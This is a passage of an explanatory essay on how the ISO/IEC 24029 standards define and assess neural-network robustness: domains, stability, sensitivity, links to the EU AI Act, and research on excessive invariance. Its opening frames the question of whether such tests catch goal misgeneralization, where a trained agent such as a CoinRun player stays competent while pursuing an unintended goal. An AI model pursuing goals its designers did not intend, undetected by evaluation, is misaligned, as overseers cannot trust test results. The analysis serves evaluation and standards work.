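# Robustness in the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, and whether it captures goal misgeneralization

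## The ISO/IEC 24029 series and how an assessment runs

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks, the kind of program behind most current artificial intelligence. Robustness here means, roughly, that a system keeps performing well when conditions change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the series jointly. It is mainly useful to people who have to test an AI system before others rely on it.

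Researchers in AI safety have described a failure called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent under new conditions but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Whether a test of maintained performance would catch this failure depends on what the assessor measures, and therefore on how the series defines robustness and sets out the assessment procedure.

### The three documents

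The series comes from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology. DIN, the German standards body, lists the subcommittee's Working Group 3, "Trustworthiness", as responsible for Part 1 (2021) and the draft of Part 3 (2026).

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is a technical report subtitled "Overview". According to its public preview, it "provides background about existing methods to assess the robustness of neural networks". The ISO/IEC catalogue lists only this first edition, from March 2021.

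Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023), is an International Standard. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. SC 42 prepared this part with JTC 21, the artificial intelligence committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

Part 3 is still a draft. ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (2025) is dated 8 December 2025 and carries a warning that it "may not be referred to as an International Standard". The ISO/IEC catalogue lists it as under development, with the vote closed, and the Serbian standards institute dates the close of the vote to 28 April 2026. The vote on ISO/IEC's draft of Part 2 (2022) ended on 4 October 2022, and the finished standard came out about ten months later. At that pace Part 3 would appear in early 2027, though the committee is not bound to that schedule.

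ISO sells the published texts. The only parts anyone can read for free are a preview of Part 1 that ends with clause 4.2, the front matter of Part 2, the opening clauses of the 2022 draft of Part 2, and the December 2025 draft of Part 3. In *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on robustness in European law, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often use their own definitions instead because copyright restricts access to the standards.

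Part 1 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements and an organisation cannot claim conformity to it. An International Standard can contain requirements, and ISO's drafting rules reserve the word "shall" for them. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation may depart from and still conform. The December 2025 draft of Part 3 uses both words close together. It says that developers "shall" set thresholds for robustness and justify them in writing, and that they "should" begin from the system's intended use and work down to the difficulties the system is likely to meet. If the draft became a standard as it stands, a team without thresholds would not conform, but a team that started from observed failures still could.

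### Networks, training and shift

The preview of Part 1 defines a neural network as a "network of primitive processing elements connected by weighted links with adjustable weights". Each element takes in numbers, applies a non-linear function to them and passes the result on, so the whole network is one very large mathematical function. The introduction to Part 2 gives the example of an image classifier, which takes in the brightness values of the pixels and outputs a probability for each class (car, airplane). The program then returns the label with the highest probability. Any rule for recognizing a car is spread across the weights rather than written down by a person, which is a large part of why networks are hard to explain and to check with the methods that engineers use for ordinary software.

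During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples from a training dataset, compares the output with the desired one, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer keeps other examples, the test data, out of this process and runs the finished network on them to estimate its error on new inputs. Before this final test, the developer uses a further set, the validation data, to choose between candidate networks. A good test score is evidence about performance on new inputs only to the extent that they resemble the test data.

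Some networks learn by acting, a method called reinforcement learning. The network controls an agent, such as a video game character, and the designers write a program that assigns a number, called the reward, based on what happens. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. In CoinRun, a platform game that safety researchers have used in experiments, the reward comes when the character reaches a coin. After training, the network typically chooses its actions only from what is on the screen, without using the reward, and the designers have to infer from its behaviour what it learned to do.

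A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives later. Tamponi and colleagues describe a network that learned to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen. Its developers then tested it on X-rays from the United States, which come from a different population and also show other lung abnormalities. A shift can be much less conspicuous. If a CoinRun network trains only on levels with the coin at the far right end, putting the coin elsewhere shifts the distribution, even though every object on the screen is familiar.

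### From goals to a decision

The preview of Part 1 contains a six-step workflow that ISO/IEC calls typical for determining robustness. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to know how much background noise will harm the transcripts produced by its neural network for German speech.

Step 1 is to state the robustness goals. ISO/IEC asks, "To what degree is the system required to be robust?", and which robustness properties are of interest. The company identifies what it will test and then the metrics that would show success. For example, it might measure the share of words that the network gets wrong and allow that share to rise by at most five percentage points when noise is added. These choices form the decision criteria, which the company can submit to the relevant stakeholders for approval.

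In Step 2, the team plans the tests. It chooses its methods (in practice a combination), identifies the test environment, plans the data collection, and decides which ranges of values, types of data and edge cases to include. It then sets out the rationale, objectives, design and proposed analysis in a testing protocol, along with rules for monitoring and record-keeping. For more detail on the protocol's contents, ISO/IEC refers to the clinical investigation plan in ISO 14155, a standard for trials of medical devices. The comparison is sensible because writing a protocol before a trial makes it harder for researchers to pick a measure of success that fits the results.

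In Step 3, the team runs the tests in the real world, in simulation or in both. In Step 4, it analyses the outcomes with the metrics from Step 1. Step 5 is to interpret the analysis. ISO/IEC describes this step in a single sentence, although it can require a good deal of judgement. For example, the company may interpret a six-point rise in errors differently if nearly all of it comes from recordings made beside a building site than if errors rise by six points everywhere.

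Step 6 is to decide whether the system has met the test objectives. If it has not, the team looks for the weak point and returns to the step that contains it to add goals, re-plan the tests, or modify the metrics. Modifying a metric is reasonable when the metric was poor, but it also lets a team that has failed a test choose an easier one. The workflow's main check on this is stakeholder approval, which is optional.

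The written steps provide for going back in this way when a system fails, but not when it passes on a badly chosen metric. The analysis in Step 4 uses the metrics from Step 1, so a property that none of those metrics measures will probably not affect the decision, however carefully the team does everything else. Detecting a failure such as goal misgeneralization therefore depends heavily on the metrics chosen in Step 1.

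The choice of test data matters almost as much. ISO/IEC lists several aspects of the data that can affect robustness, including its scale and diversity, the range of outliers, the use of real or synthetic examples, and how the developer divides it between training and testing. The preview mostly omits methods of sourcing data. The speech company can easily mix noise into clean recordings by computer, but the result may not sound much like a real kitchen.

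Testing can reveal a network's weakness to adversarial examples but does not fix it. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to mislead a network. The preview of Part 1 describes the resulting errors as "built-in malfunctions" of deep networks and the known countermeasures as effective "to a certain degree only".

### Three families of methods

Statistical methods run the network on datasets and compute metrics, with some level of confidence in the result. Formal methods prove that a mathematical property holds over a domain, meaning a whole region of inputs. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement.

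The first and last of these both rely on observing what the system does, and in the preview of Part 1, ISO/IEC acknowledges that the methods could be divided simply into observation and proof. It splits observation in two because of reproducibility. A second team can reproduce a statistical measure from the same dataset. But if the speech company asks a panel of listeners whether the transcripts are still usable, the next panel may disagree. Statistical analysis can help with the panel's answers, but they remain subjective. ISO/IEC concludes that an assessor will usually need both kinds of method together.

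Formal methods can provide proof, which neither kind of observation can. In the introduction to the published Part 2, ISO/IEC states that statistical analysis is enough to demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but that proving it takes formal analysis. However, formal methods can be hard to apply to large networks.

Part 2 covers formal methods, and the draft of Part 3 covers statistical methods. Empirical methods have only a clause in Part 1 and no methodology document of their own, even though they give a person the most opportunity to notice something nobody had thought to measure.

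### Robustness in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives these documents a possible legal use. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and medical devices. The article contains no metrics or thresholds, as Tamponi and colleagues complain. The EU leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request.

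A provider need not follow a harmonised standard, but if it does, the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks the finished standard against the Act, and this presumption of conformity takes effect when a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal.

No part of ISO/IEC 24029 appears to have become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC (2023) adopted the text of Part 1 as a European technical report, approved on 17 December 2023. Tamponi and colleagues at one point call this report a harmonised standard, but they are using the term loosely, because adoption by the European bodies does not put a reference in the Official Journal. They also report that CEN and CENELEC had not yet adopted Part 2 by late 2025, and Part 3 is unfinished.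 The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management rather than robustness.

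A European standard on robustness is in early preparation. The original plan was for one document on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. The Serbian institute's entry for it, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), shows a comment stage that closed on 6 January 2026. By July the plan had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the second part of EN 18229 as "Transparency" and has no part on accuracy or robustness. Both subjects have since returned as separate projects with a start date of 4 August 2026. Part 4 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is on accuracy, and Part 5 is on robustness. The entry for Part 5 gives a planned number, EN 18229-5, but no draft. A guide to robustness from AESIA, the Spanish supervisor for AI, still refers to the old joint draft.

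According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this year's amendment of the Act delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and lifts. The EU gave the late arrival of harmonised standards as one reason for the delay, but the new dates apply even if the standards aren't ready. A provider may therefore have to show robustness under Article 15 before there is a harmonised standard on how to do it. Tamponi and colleagues think regulators may adopt Part 1's definition of robustness for the Act.

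## What the standards mean by robustness

ISO/IEC (2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" (Part 1, clause 3.6, public preview). The December 2025 draft of Part 3 repeats this wording (ISO/IEC, 2025). No useful system meets this definition literally, so an assessor can apply it only after stating which inputs the system has to handle, which changes it has to withstand and how much performance it may lose.

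### The definition phrase by phrase

The word "ability" covers what a system would do as well as what it has done, so a finite set of tests can support a claim of robustness but not prove it. Robustness is assessed by degree, although "ability" also suggests that a system either has it or lacks it. In clause 4.1.1 of the Part 1 preview, ISO/IEC describes robustness properties as showing "the degree to which the system performs with atypical data", meaning data unlike what the system normally receives.

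The series covers neural networks, but it defines robustness for an "AI system", which usually contains more than its network. A speech recogniser might also include a program that filters the audio and another that sends a human typist any recordings the network cannot transcribe. In the December 2025 draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC accepts organisational measures such as this handover as a way of achieving robustness. The assessor may then test whether the system detects a disturbance and hands over in time, so a system can be robust even if its network is not. Conversely, a robust network can end up in a system that is not robust. For example, developers often round a network's weights so that it will run on a phone, and the draft recommends checking statistically whether such a change has made the system less robust.

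The phrase "its level" makes robustness relative to the system's own starting point. Suppose one speech recogniser gets 95% of words right in a quiet room and 88% in a noisy one, while another gets 85% and 84%. The second is more robust, but the first is still the better choice for the noisy room. A robustness result therefore means little without an accuracy result. Tamponi and colleagues likewise assume that the assessor starts with a trained and tested system whose performance under standard conditions is already known.

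The main problem with the definition is the phrase "any circumstances". If the noise of a passing train completely covers a sentence, the recording doesn't contain the words, so no recogniser can recover them. Only a program whose performance cannot get any worse could meet the definition literally, such as a recogniser that returns a blank page for every recording and so gets every word wrong in all conditions.

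A note to clause 3.6 broadens the phrase further. ISO/IEC explains that Part 1 mainly describes changes to the input data, but that the definition is broader in order "not to exclude hardware failure". For instance, a faulty memory chip could alter some of the weights, and the network would then respond differently to unchanged recordings. The definition covers this case, although the methods in the draft of Part 3 mostly vary the data.

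### What performance means

In software engineering, "performance" typically means speed and efficiency, whereas in AI it means how well a system does its intended tasks, according to the final draft of ISO/IEC 25059 as quoted by arc42, a website on software quality. The 24029 series uses the AI sense, so a speech recogniser that takes twice as long over noisy recordings but transcribes them equally well has maintained its performance.

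The published version of 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2023), defines robustness without the ambiguous word "performance". Robustness is the "degree to which an AI system can maintain its level of functional correctness", again under any circumstances. Functional correctness is the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. ISO/IEC adds in a note that AI systems do not usually provide this in all observed circumstances, because some rate of error is normal for them. A robust system therefore maintains a rate of correct results and can still get individual cases wrong. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC equates performance with functional correctness in this sense.

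Someone still has to decide what counts as correct. For a speech recogniser, a person can type out a reference transcript. The CoinRun agent's moves have no equivalent reference, so the assessor has to choose another measure, such as how often the agent reaches the coin.

Assessors who agree on the correct answers can still count errors in several ways. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects harmless videos for children. Its precision is the share of the selected videos that are harmless, and its recall is the share of all harmless videos that it selects. Precision matters more here, because losing some good videos is better than showing a child a bad one. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may prefer high recall and accept false alarms. A disturbance can leave one of these numbers unchanged and greatly reduce the other, so whether a system has maintained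 its level of performance can depend on which metric the assessor picked.

In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC also tries to separate robustness assessment from performance analysis. Performance analysis measures accuracy with and without some feature of the input to understand or improve the system, while robustness assessment measures how the system responds to an unwanted condition. The two can involve the same comparison and differ only in purpose, so someone reading the results afterwards may struggle to tell which was done.

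### The wording in neighbouring documents

The definition seems to have come from ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for AI. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) trace it to the standard's 2021 draft, which used the words "ability" and "performance", as Part 1 does. The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059 changed "ability" to "degree" but kept "performance". The text published in 2023 introduced "functional correctness". Wang and colleagues think "degree" puts more weight on measurement. That seems right, though Part 1 already raises the question of what degree of robustness a system needs.

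The standards differ on how robustness relates to reliability. ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, and the introductions to Part 2 and the draft of Part 3 both cite this arrangement. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2021 draft of 22989 instead makes reliability part of robustness, as does an older technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028. The difference doesn't affect how one measures the effect of noise, but it could matter in a contract that requires only a "reliable" system, since reliability includes robustness under 25059 but not necessarily under the other scheme. A revision of 25059 is under way, and the European edition of the draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), keeps both the definition of robustness and its place under reliability.

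Clause 5.5 of the published 25059 also lists some of the circumstances ISO/IEC has in mind, including unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs, external interference and environmental conditions. The last item, "attributes related to the proper operation of the system as intended by its developers", is not a circumstance. Wang and colleagues report nearly the same words from TR 24028, where they describe qualities that robustness may include, so the item probably came by mistake from a list of qualities. The phrase "as intended by its developers" is therefore weak evidence that the standard's idea of robustness covers a system's goals.

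TR 24028 defines robustness more modestly for classifiers. In Wang and colleagues' summary, a robust classifier is consistently right about known inputs and about unknown inputs that are not significantly different from them. Unlike the phrase "any circumstances", this definition limits the inputs. The 24029 series uses a domain to set such limits.

### The domain

In clause 3.1 of the published Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) defines a domain as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". An attribute is a property that a person or a program can distinguish, either by number or by kind. One example is a network that processes text. The number of possible texts is unlimited, but every sentence has a maximum length, which can serve as an attribute.

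The other example is a system that captures faces. Faces must be at least 40 by 40 pixels, and typically more than 70% of each face must be visible. The system can detect half-profile faces, but less accurately. It works best with the camera at face height, and gets worse as the view moves more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on.

The face example shows that a domain need not have a sharp boundary. If half-profile faces belong to the domain at a lower accuracy, the system has no single level of performance to maintain, so the assessor needs separate figures for frontal and half-profile faces. The draft of Part 3 provides for this by requiring the team to evaluate robustness in each part of the domain against its own threshold. The team may divide the domain into regions for this purpose, but it must justify the division because a convenient one could skew the result.

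A domain is bounded if it contains a finite number of objects, but it can still be very large. ISO/IEC gives the example of colour images with $n$ pixels. Each pixel has three colour values with 256 possible settings each, so there are at most $256^{3n}$ different images. For a picture of 40 by 40 pixels, $n$ is 1,600 and the total has more than 11,000 digits. Most of these images are meaningless noise, but even the tiny fraction that show faces are far too many to test one by one.

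In clause 5.2 of the published Part 2, ISO/IEC calls robustness "inseparable from the domain where a neural network is operating" and requires a domain to have clearly defined attributes. This requirement was weaker in the 2022 draft, where ISO/IEC wrote only that a domain needs such attributes "to be of practical use" (ISO/IEC, 2022). In the published text, ISO/IEC also recommends that the training data represent the data the network will receive in use.

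A clearly defined list of attributes can still leave out one that matters. For example, a limit on sentence length does not distinguish contracts from jokes. A team describing the domain of the CoinRun agent might list level length, obstacles and backgrounds but forget the coin's position. Readers of the description then can't tell whether the team meant to include levels with the coin in the middle.

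### In-domain and out-of-distribution robustness

In the December 2025 draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC uses the domain to divide robustness into two kinds. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany.

In-domain robustness covers rare or difficult conditions within the intended domain. Distant background speech is one such condition, and a poor microphone or a damaged audio file would be others. Unusual content counts too, such as the many English technical terms that German has absorbed, which belong to the domain but look and sound unlike most German words. ISO/IEC also places adversarial examples in this category.

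Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs or conditions outside the intended domain. Austrian German differs from the German of Germany in vocabulary and pronunciation, so the company can test this kind of robustness by trying the recogniser on Austrian speakers. The results let users know what to expect in Austria, without implying that the product was designed for use there. The company could go on to test Swiss German, or every form of German in the world.

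It is sometimes hard to tell whether a recording is in the domain. Many Bavarian speakers sound more like Austrians than like people from Hamburg, but they live in Germany, so they are presumably in the domain. An assessor who wanted a good in-domain score would have an incentive to leave them out, which is one reason to write down the domain's boundary before testing.

A further example in the draft concerns the mix of speakers. Suppose the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women, and the recogniser is then used where 80% of speakers are men. ISO/IEC treats this as an out-of-distribution condition because the observed performance may change, even though each recording on its own would fit the domain. The arithmetic is simple. If the recogniser gets a share $a$ of words right for men and $b$ for women, and a share $p$ of the speech comes from men, then overall accuracy is

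$$pa + (1-p)b.$$

If the recogniser were 95% accurate for men and 85% for women, its overall accuracy would be 90% on the even mix, 93% on the new mix of 80% men, and 87% on a mix of 80% women. It would transcribe any particular person equally well in all three cases. If it were equally accurate for both groups, the mix would not affect its overall accuracy.

This example does not fit well with Part 2, which defines a domain as a set of possible inputs. The set stays the same when the proportions of men's and women's voices change, so describing it cannot show the change. The assessor also has to record how often each kind of input is supposed to occur.

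The intended domain can also differ from the training data. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describes distribution-shift robustness as how well a model generalises to data whose distribution differs from that of its training data, and puts this description in the clause on in-domain robustness. That placement makes sense if the training data covered only part of the intended domain. For example, if the designers of CoinRun write down beforehand that the agent should find the coin anywhere, but train it only with coins at the right-hand end, a test on levels with a moved coin measures in-domain robustness. The same test would measure out-of-distribution robustness if the domain they had written down included only levels with the coin on the right.

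### Robustness of what, and to what

The philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote offer a more general way to organise these choices. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the two philosophers treat robustness as a relation between a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance threshold. The target is what has to stay steady, such as the share of words that a speech recogniser gets right. The modifier is what changes, such as the background noise. The domain is where the claim has to hold, and the tolerance threshold is how far the target may move. Whether a system is robust depends on how these four are specified.

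The idea also has a simple mathematical form. Let $A_0$ be the system's performance under normal conditions and $A_m$ its performance under a change $m$. Within the stated domain, the system is robust to a set of changes $M$, with tolerance $t$, if

$$A_0 - A_m \le t \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } M.$$

The definition in Part 1 names a target in general terms and sets everything else to the most demanding value possible, so $M$ contains every possible change and $t$ is zero. A practical assessment has to choose a smaller $M$ and usually a larger $t$.

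Tamponi and colleagues prefer to ask two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is about performance and how to measure it, and the second is about the perturbations. The answer to the second depends heavily on how the network is used. Protection against adversarial attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus, because nobody is trying to corrupt the epidemiologist's data.

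To show how much the answers can differ, they compare the tuberculosis network from the previous section with one that detects kidney cancer in images of stained tissue. Both are convolutional networks, a type common in image analysis, and researchers judged both by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. In the tuberculosis study, researchers compared the network's score on Chinese X-rays with its score on American ones. In the kidney cancer study, researchers measured the score under six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths, and also counted how often the attacks succeeded. A good result in either study could accurately be called "robust AUROC", but a hospital could not infer from one result how the network would do in the other test.

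### Whether the definition is too vague

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general definitions of robustness are too abstract to be useful in practice. For example, one definition is that small changes in a robust model's input cause only small changes in its output, but this doesn't specify what counts as small or which output matters. A more careful version requires performance under certain small perturbations to stay similar to performance without them, but someone still has to specify which perturbations and how similar. Each answer makes the definition more specific to one case. They conclude that a single definition for all systems leaves providers too much to interpret and lets them make arbitrary choices.

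They wrote this when Part 3 was a plan whose level of detail they could not yet judge. The December 2025 draft addresses part of the criticism. It requires an organisation using statistical methods to define and document the intended domain and its relevant attributes, state whether it is assessing in-domain or out-of-distribution robustness, and identify the atypical conditions or alternative domains. The organisation must also specify the perturbations and set thresholds with a written justification. If the chosen method needs it, the organisation must also state what the system should do under perturbation, for example keep its output the same or change it only within limits.

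This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody can apply the definition, but it doesn't answer the complaint about arbitrary choices, because the draft contains no figures for any particular use. One company could allow its recogniser to lose two percentage points and another ten, and both could conform if they documented their reasons. A company that sets no threshold at the outset has to set one during development, in light of the system's baseline performance, so it has some room to pick a number it expects to meet. Tamponi and colleagues want separate standards for each field that list the relevant perturbations and give guidance on acceptable thresholds. In the draft, ISO/IEC maintains that nobody could draw up an exhaustive list of ways to specify the conditions, because these depend so much on the use. That may well be true for AI systems as a whole, but it is a weaker reason not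 to list them for hospital X-rays, where the range of scanners and patients is fairly well known.

### The definition filled in for one system

For the company with the German recogniser, a complete specification might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Wording in Part 1 | What the company specifies | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| "AI system" | System | The network and the program that filters the audio, running on the company's servers |
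| "level of performance" | Target | Share of words transcribed wrongly, judged against transcripts typed by people |
| "its" | Baseline | 8% of words wrong in quiet recordings |
| "any circumstances" | Domain | Adults speaking German as spoken in Germany, one at a time, half of them men and half women |
| "any circumstances" | Modifier | Other people talking in the background, 10 to 20 decibels quieter than the speaker |
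| "maintain" | Tolerance | A rise of at most five percentage points at every noise level tested |

The claim is now that the recogniser gets no more than 13% of words wrong when other people are talking in the background at these levels. This is an in-domain property, and a test can show it to be false. If the worst result is 12%, the recogniser is robust under this specification, but the company has learned nothing about Austrian speakers or a failing server. The company may also have missed a problem inside the domain, because the metric counts every word equally. If background talk makes the recogniser drop the word *nicht* ("not") more often, some sentences will come out with the opposite meaning, but the recogniser will still pass if the total error rate is no more than 13%.

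## Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

The company with the German recogniser set a limit on how far the share of wrong words may rise. To prove something about a network, an assessor must state more exactly how the output should respond to changes in the input. In clause 5 of the published Part 2, ISO/IEC describes four properties for this purpose: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. It expects that others may follow. In the December 2025 draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC restates all four for statistical testing. There, a team can sometimes leave them unstated because its choice of test data already reflects what it expects.

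### Stability

Stability is the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed" (published Part 2, clause 3.5). The 2022 draft and the published text of Part 2 both give the example of a photograph that the network correctly labels as a car. The network is stable around this photograph if it also labels every copy rotated by up to 5 degrees as a car.

To write this generally, let $f(x)$ be the label that the network gives to an input $x$, and let $d(x, x')$ measure how far apart two inputs are. The network is stable at $x$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ if

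$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

In the car example, the distance is the angle of rotation and $\varepsilon$ is 5 degrees. Researchers more often measure distance by brightness, such as the largest change in any single pixel. A slight rotation can be a large change by that measure, because moving the edge of a dark car across a bright sky changes some pixels completely even though the picture looks almost the same. The claim therefore depends on the choice of distance. It also covers every angle between 0 and 5 degrees, and there are infinitely many of them.

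The published Part 2 requires a stability criterion to define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected stability property. The assessor can ask a closed question, such as whether the label stays the same for rotations of up to 5 degrees, or an open one, such as how far the picture can turn before the label changes. The open form is useful for comparing two networks, provided they do the same task and the assessor checks the same property on the same domain.

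A network that labels every picture "car" is perfectly stable but useless, like the recogniser that returns only blank pages, so the example starts from a photograph that the network already labels correctly. ISO/IEC notes that a stability criterion relies on existing knowledge of the expected output, and considers it well suited to domains where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout. It advises against using stability on chaotic systems, except to compare networks. Long-range weather forecasting would be an example, since a tiny difference in today's measurements can correctly lead to a different forecast.

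### Local and global properties

The car property is local, meaning it concerns one sample and its surroundings. Proving it for 10,000 test photographs does not guarantee it for the next photograph a customer takes. A global property holds over all possible inputs. According to the published Part 2, assessors more often verify local properties because they are easier to specify.

A classifier that has to tell cars from aeroplanes cannot be stable everywhere, so requiring the formula above to hold for every $x$ does not give a useful global property. Suppose distance is measured by brightness, and someone changes a picture of a car into a picture of an aeroplane in many steps, each smaller than $\varepsilon$. If the label may not change at any step, the aeroplane ends up with the label "car". A useful global property has to state which outputs are acceptable for which inputs.

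Engineers can specify how a network must behave over a range of inputs when each input means something by itself. ISO/IEC's example is a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. An engineer could require that the network never outputs a climb command when the nearest aircraft is more than 50 kilometres away, and could state the valid range for each distance and speed. The value of a single pixel has no such meaning. To write an equivalent rule for photographs, the engineer would have to define which combinations of pixel values show a car, which is largely the task the network is meant to do.

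### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. Taken literally, it is just the opposite of stability, but assessors use it mainly for networks that output a number. Suppose a network estimates the diameter of a tumour from a scan. The estimate will hardly ever stay exactly the same when the patient lies at a slightly different angle, so the assessor sets a limit $\delta$ on the variation:

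$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

For instance, a turn of up to 3 degrees may change the estimate by at most 1 millimetre. The assessor must specify the domain and the threshold beforehand. With $\delta = 0$, the condition reduces to stability.

Notes in the 2022 draft of Part 2 define stability as "not responding to change when input change is noise" and sensitivity as "responding to change when input change is informative". On this reading, a good network needs both. In the published Part 2, however, the second note says that a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs" when the input changes are informative, which contradicts the definition directly above it. This looks like an editing slip, and only the draft's version makes sense.

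A network can stay within an upper limit on variation by ignoring informative changes. If the tumour grows from 10 to 15 millimetres and the network reports 10 both times, it stays within any upper limit. The assessor also needs a lower limit, for example that growth of 5 millimetres must raise the estimate by at least 4. Clause 5.4 of the published Part 2 does not require one. The December 2025 draft of Part 3 comes closer, with a test for programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The tester adds a positive phrase to the end of the text and checks that the program's confidence in "positive" rises. But the draft also allows a weaker check, that the confidence does not fall by more than a threshold, and a program that ignored the added phrase would pass it.

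### Deciding which changes are noise

All of this assumes that somebody has already sorted the possible changes into noise and information. A second voice in the background is noise for the company's dictation product, but a product that takes the minutes of a meeting should transcribe it. The recording is the same in both cases, so the assessor cannot tell from the data whether the voice is noise.

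The draft of Part 3 suggests testing whether a network is stable when its input image is rotated or mirrored. This suits photographs of cars, but a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, and a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, as in a rare real condition. In the 2022 draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC wrote that variations in weather and lighting are typically not expected to change a network's output, but a self-driving car should slow down in fog. The published text replaces "output" with "robustness", which removes the false claim but gives the assessor less guidance.

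*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines the distinction formally. It assumes an oracle $o$, a person or an ideal rule that gives the right answer for any input. A change $\Delta$ to an input $x$ is a nuisance if $o(x + \Delta) = o(x)$, and it is semantic if $o(x + \Delta) \ne o(x)$. Whether a change is a nuisance therefore depends on both the task and the input. For example, a handwritten 8 turned upside down is still an 8, but the same rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

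### Networks that are too stable

A network can fail by giving the same label to two inputs whose correct labels differ, which researchers call excessive invariance. In the notation above, $f(x') = f(x)$ although $o(x') \ne o(x)$.

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated it with an image classifier that they could run backwards. For each picture, the classifier computes a long list of numbers. It uses the first 1,000 as scores for the 1,000 possible classes and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get the picture that would produce this combination. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The classifier's error rate was close to that of a standard network (29.5% against 28.7%), so the result can't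 be put down to a weak network. A similar attack worked on ResNet-152, a common type of network that cannot be run backwards. The researchers attribute the problem largely to the usual training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using more evidence than it needs to predict the label.

Those changes replaced most of what a person sees in the picture, and no assessor would require a network to be stable under them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes within the region where a network is supposed to be stable, using MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but networks that were too stable still classified the image as a 3.

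Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that came with a mathematical proof. For 87% of the test images, the proof guaranteed the right label under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, where 0 is black and 1 is white. They altered digits within this limit, some by program and some by hand, and asked people what they saw. The network's label matched people's answers for 60% of the images altered by program but only 12% of those altered by hand, which is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed only that the label would stay the same. The people who specified the property had assumed that the right answer would stay the same too.

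The problem is general. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns an input $x$ into a member of another class. If the assessor demands stability over a distance $\varepsilon$ larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, any network that meets the demand at $x$ must misclassify at least one input. If the assessor chooses a smaller $\varepsilon$, the network may still change its answer after a larger but harmless change, such as shifting the whole digit sideways. The assessor could avoid both problems with a distance measure that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because one could then label any new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

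A limit smaller than 0.4 reduces this problem but does not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 were more prone to this failure than networks without such training. Jacobsen (2019) had reported the same pattern in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. The evidence comes mostly from handwritten digits, the only image task on which anyone had then achieved strong stability. Tramèr and colleagues expected the trade-off to appear in photographs once networks became stable enough there. Requiring stability when a car is rotated by 5 degrees is much safer, because the rotation does not change the correct label.

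Later work suggests that training can reduce the trade-off. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on MNIST in several ways and measured its accuracy.

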